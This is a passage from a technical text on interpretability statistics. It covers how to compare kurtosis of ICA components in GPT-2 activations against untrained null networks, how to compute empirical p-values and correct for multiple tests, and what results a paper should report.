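| Effect on next-token predictions | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet run |

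The two most useful missing checks for the header component are counting the documents it comes from and repeating the analysis on untrained networks. The document count matters because repeated headers could come from a few documents that share a template.

### A fair comparison with null networks

A comparison is fair if only the property under test differs. Korznikov and colleagues gave their partly frozen SAEs the same initialisation, data order and hyperparameters as the fully trained ones. For ICA, the trained and null networks should receive the same tokens, preprocessing and search.

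The number of components can differ between the trained and null layers, because Liu and Han's pipeline halves it whenever a layer fails to converge, down to a minimum of 16. If the trained layer keeps 768 components and the null layer only 384, their highest kurtosis values come from searches of different sizes. The analyst can avoid this by using the largest number of components at which every network converges.

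Unequal computing effort can also bias the result. A search that stops too early tends to return directions that are closer to Gaussian, so the trained network looks more unusual if the search on a null network hasn't converged. All networks need the same iteration limit and stopping rule. If the analyst keeps the best of five ICA runs for the trained network, each null network also needs the best of five.

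Several random seeds are necessary because the results depend on the null network's weights, the sampled documents and the starting point of ICA. Hyvärinen (2013) warns in *Independent component analysis: recent advances* that most ICA algorithms start at a random point and make local improvements, with no guarantee of finding the best solution.

Agreement between runs is useful evidence that a component is reliable. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013) developed a test of this for brain imaging in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*. They run ICA separately on each person's data and accept a component if a sufficiently similar one appears in another person's results. Their null hypothesis is that ICA returns a random rotation of the whitened data and that people's true components are unrelated.

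For a language model, separate sets of documents can take the place of people. In a shared whitened space with 768 dimensions, two directions from different runs match significantly if their cosine similarity exceeds about 0.19, after correcting for all 589,824 possible pairs. Directions with that similarity share only about 4% of their variance, so the threshold is low. A random lookup table would also pass this test, because it has the same single-token directions whichever documents the analyst samples.

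Hyvärinen and Ramkumar compare patterns of activity as well as directions, and activity patterns can be compared across networks with different weights. An analyst could correlate the "after" component's scores with those of every component in an untrained network on the same tokens. A close match would show that the component does not require training.

The comparison should cover the whole distribution and the highest values, because a single average can mislead. The 50 audited GPT-2 components have a mean excess kurtosis of 44 but a median of 23.5. Without the two highest values, 298 and 194, the mean falls to 35. Plotting the sorted values for each network and layer would show whether training changes the typical component, the extreme ones or both.

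### The empirical p-value

Before looking at the results, the analyst chooses one statistic, such as the highest held-out kurtosis in a layer, and computes it for the trained network and for $m$ null networks. If $b$ of the null values match or exceed the trained network's value, the formula given earlier gives a p-value of $(1+b)/(1+m)$. With 19 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05.

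Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both $b$ and $m$. If the trained network were just another draw from the null, its value would be equally likely to have any of the $m+1$ possible ranks. The simpler ratio $b/m$ does not account for this and rejects a true null too often. With 20 runs and a 5% threshold, the false rejection rate would be 9.5% (2 of 21 ranks).

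*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that counting the original result as one of the runs gives the same p-value as a simple proportion. The proof requires distinct null draws. New Gaussian weights meet this requirement, but shuffling a few labels can produce the same arrangement twice. According to Phipson and Smyth, the formula then slightly overstates the p-value.

The choice of null matters more than these details. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several options that need little compute, including a random rotation of the residual stream. That null is useless for direction kurtosis because rotation leaves the highest kurtosis unchanged. Every run ties with the original, so the p-value is 1 whatever the network has learned.

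Experiments in the same paper show how much the baseline can change a conclusion. Classifiers trained on BERT's activations to recognise positive and negative film reviews did much better than guessing in every layer. However, they did not do significantly better in any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT.

Another experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and this fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers. In the final layers, the trained network exceeded the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. With 100 runs, the p-value could not go below 0.0099 however large the difference was, so a paper needs to report the size of the difference too. For the highest kurtosis, the null distribution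 may be very skewed, so listing all the null values is more informative than giving the difference in standard deviations.

A small p-value rejects only the null that the analyst tested. Massive activations, for example, can produce one without any readable feature.

### False discoveries among hundreds of components

GPT-2 Small can have 768 ICA components in each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in total. If none of them differed from the null, about 460 would still pass a 5% test. With 1,000 null runs, the incorrect formula $b/m$ would also give about nine components a p-value of exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them.

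The simplest correction compares every component with the highest kurtosis in each of the 19 null runs. If a layer has nothing unusual, the chance that any of its components exceeds all 19 values is at most 5%. The "after" component would probably fail this strict test, because the best directions in a random table have an excess kurtosis of about 365.

A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted components that are false positives. The analyst sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

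$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,\alpha}{K\,C(K)}.$$

The $i$ components with the smallest p-values then count as discoveries. For independent tests, $C(K) = 1$. *Brain Reactions to Opening and Closing the Eyes*, a brain-imaging study, uses the stricter $C(K) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$, which also covers dependent tests. For 768 components, this sum is about 7.2.

The minimum p-value limits what this method can detect. The table shows how many of the 768 components in a layer must reach that minimum before any counts as a discovery at $\alpha = 0.05$.

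| Null runs | Lowest possible p-value | Components needed, independent tests | Components needed, any dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 768 | Impossible |
| 99 | 0.01 | 154 | Impossible |
| 999 | 0.001 | 16 | 111 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 2 | 12 |

Nineteen runs are therefore enough to test one statistic per layer but not to test hundreds of components separately.

A p-value for a single component also requires something to compare the component with in each null run, and component 192 in one network has no special relation to component 192 in another. Counting the components above a threshold avoids this problem. If 40 components in the trained layer exceed an excess kurtosis of 150 and the null networks average 30, an untrained network would produce about 75% as many such components as the trained one. The count does not identify which of the 40 are due to training.

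The statistic also has to match the claim. The header component would fail any of these tests on raw kurtosis, even if it depends on learned context. A suitable statistic is the average difference in its score between texts where the label repeats and otherwise identical texts where it does not. Null networks have no header component, so the analyst would train a classifier in each network to separate the two kinds of text, then compare accuracies. An analyst who picks a property after inspecting hundreds of components has to test it on new text or correct for the whole search.

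### Why subtraction does not give a learned share

Kurtosis is a ratio, and a learned change can alter both its numerator and its denominator, so subtracting the null's excess kurtosis from the trained layer's does not isolate the effect of learning. For example, if the highest excess kurtosis is 298 in a trained layer and 200 in the null, it does not follow that learning accounts for 98, or a third of the total.

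For example, training could remove all the background variation from the "after" component. Its excess kurtosis would rise from 298 to about 1,070, but the direction would still detect only one word. The difference of about 770 would reflect cleaner detection rather than additional content.

The difference can also be negative. Suppose training adds an independent Gaussian contextual signal that doubles the variance along the same direction. The excess kurtosis falls to a quarter of 298, or about 75. Subtraction would then give a learned contribution of −223, even though half the variance now comes from training.

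The highest values in the two networks may also belong to unrelated directions, such as detectors for different words. To measure how much of a component's tail depends on context, an analyst can split its projection into token means and a remainder, as described in the previous section, and report the kurtosis of each part.

### What each pattern of results permits

The table assumes that the analyst has run the checks in each row on new documents and corrected for the number of tests.

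| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Kurtosis is no higher than in a search of Gaussian noise, or disappears on held-out documents | The data give no good evidence of a heavy-tailed direction |
| The tail disappears without first tokens or extreme coordinates | A few unusual activations produce the tail |
| The tail disappears without one document or domain | The tail depends on the dataset; a claim about a rare feature needs more examples |
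| The response follows one token, and a random table has similar kurtosis | The direction detects a token; its kurtosis is not evidence of learning |
| The direction groups related tokens, and random tables do not | Training shaped the representation of tokens |
| The response depends on context, but untrained networks distinguish the same texts equally well | The architecture and text are enough to explain the response |
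| The response depends on context, and the trained network distinguishes the texts much better | The network has learned to represent this contextual property, even if kurtosis is low |
| The previous row holds, and removing the contextual part harms predictions more than comparable changes do | The network uses the contextual information |
| The trained network's kurtosis exceeds every null value, with no further tests | Training changed the tails, for an unknown reason |

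The "after" component fits the fourth row, although nobody has published the random-table run. The header component could fit the sixth or seventh row, depending on how untrained networks perform. It could instead fit the third row if only a few documents contain its large values.

### What a paper should report

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that every interpretability paper state its null models, its uncertainty and the scope of its claim. For an analysis of kurtosis, this means reporting:

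- the kurtosis formula, the preprocessing, the context length, and the numbers of positions and documents;
- the search method, number of components, stopping rule and random seeds for each network;
- what each null keeps and removes, the number of null runs, and the full distribution and highest value for each run;
- kurtosis on held-out documents, without first tokens, and without the most influential document;
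- the frequency of the relevant token in the sample, for any component tied to a word;
- the results of changing the context while keeping the token, in trained and null networks, for any claim about context;
- the values of $b$ and $m$ behind each p-value, the number of components tested and the correction used;
- which of these checks the researchers did not run.
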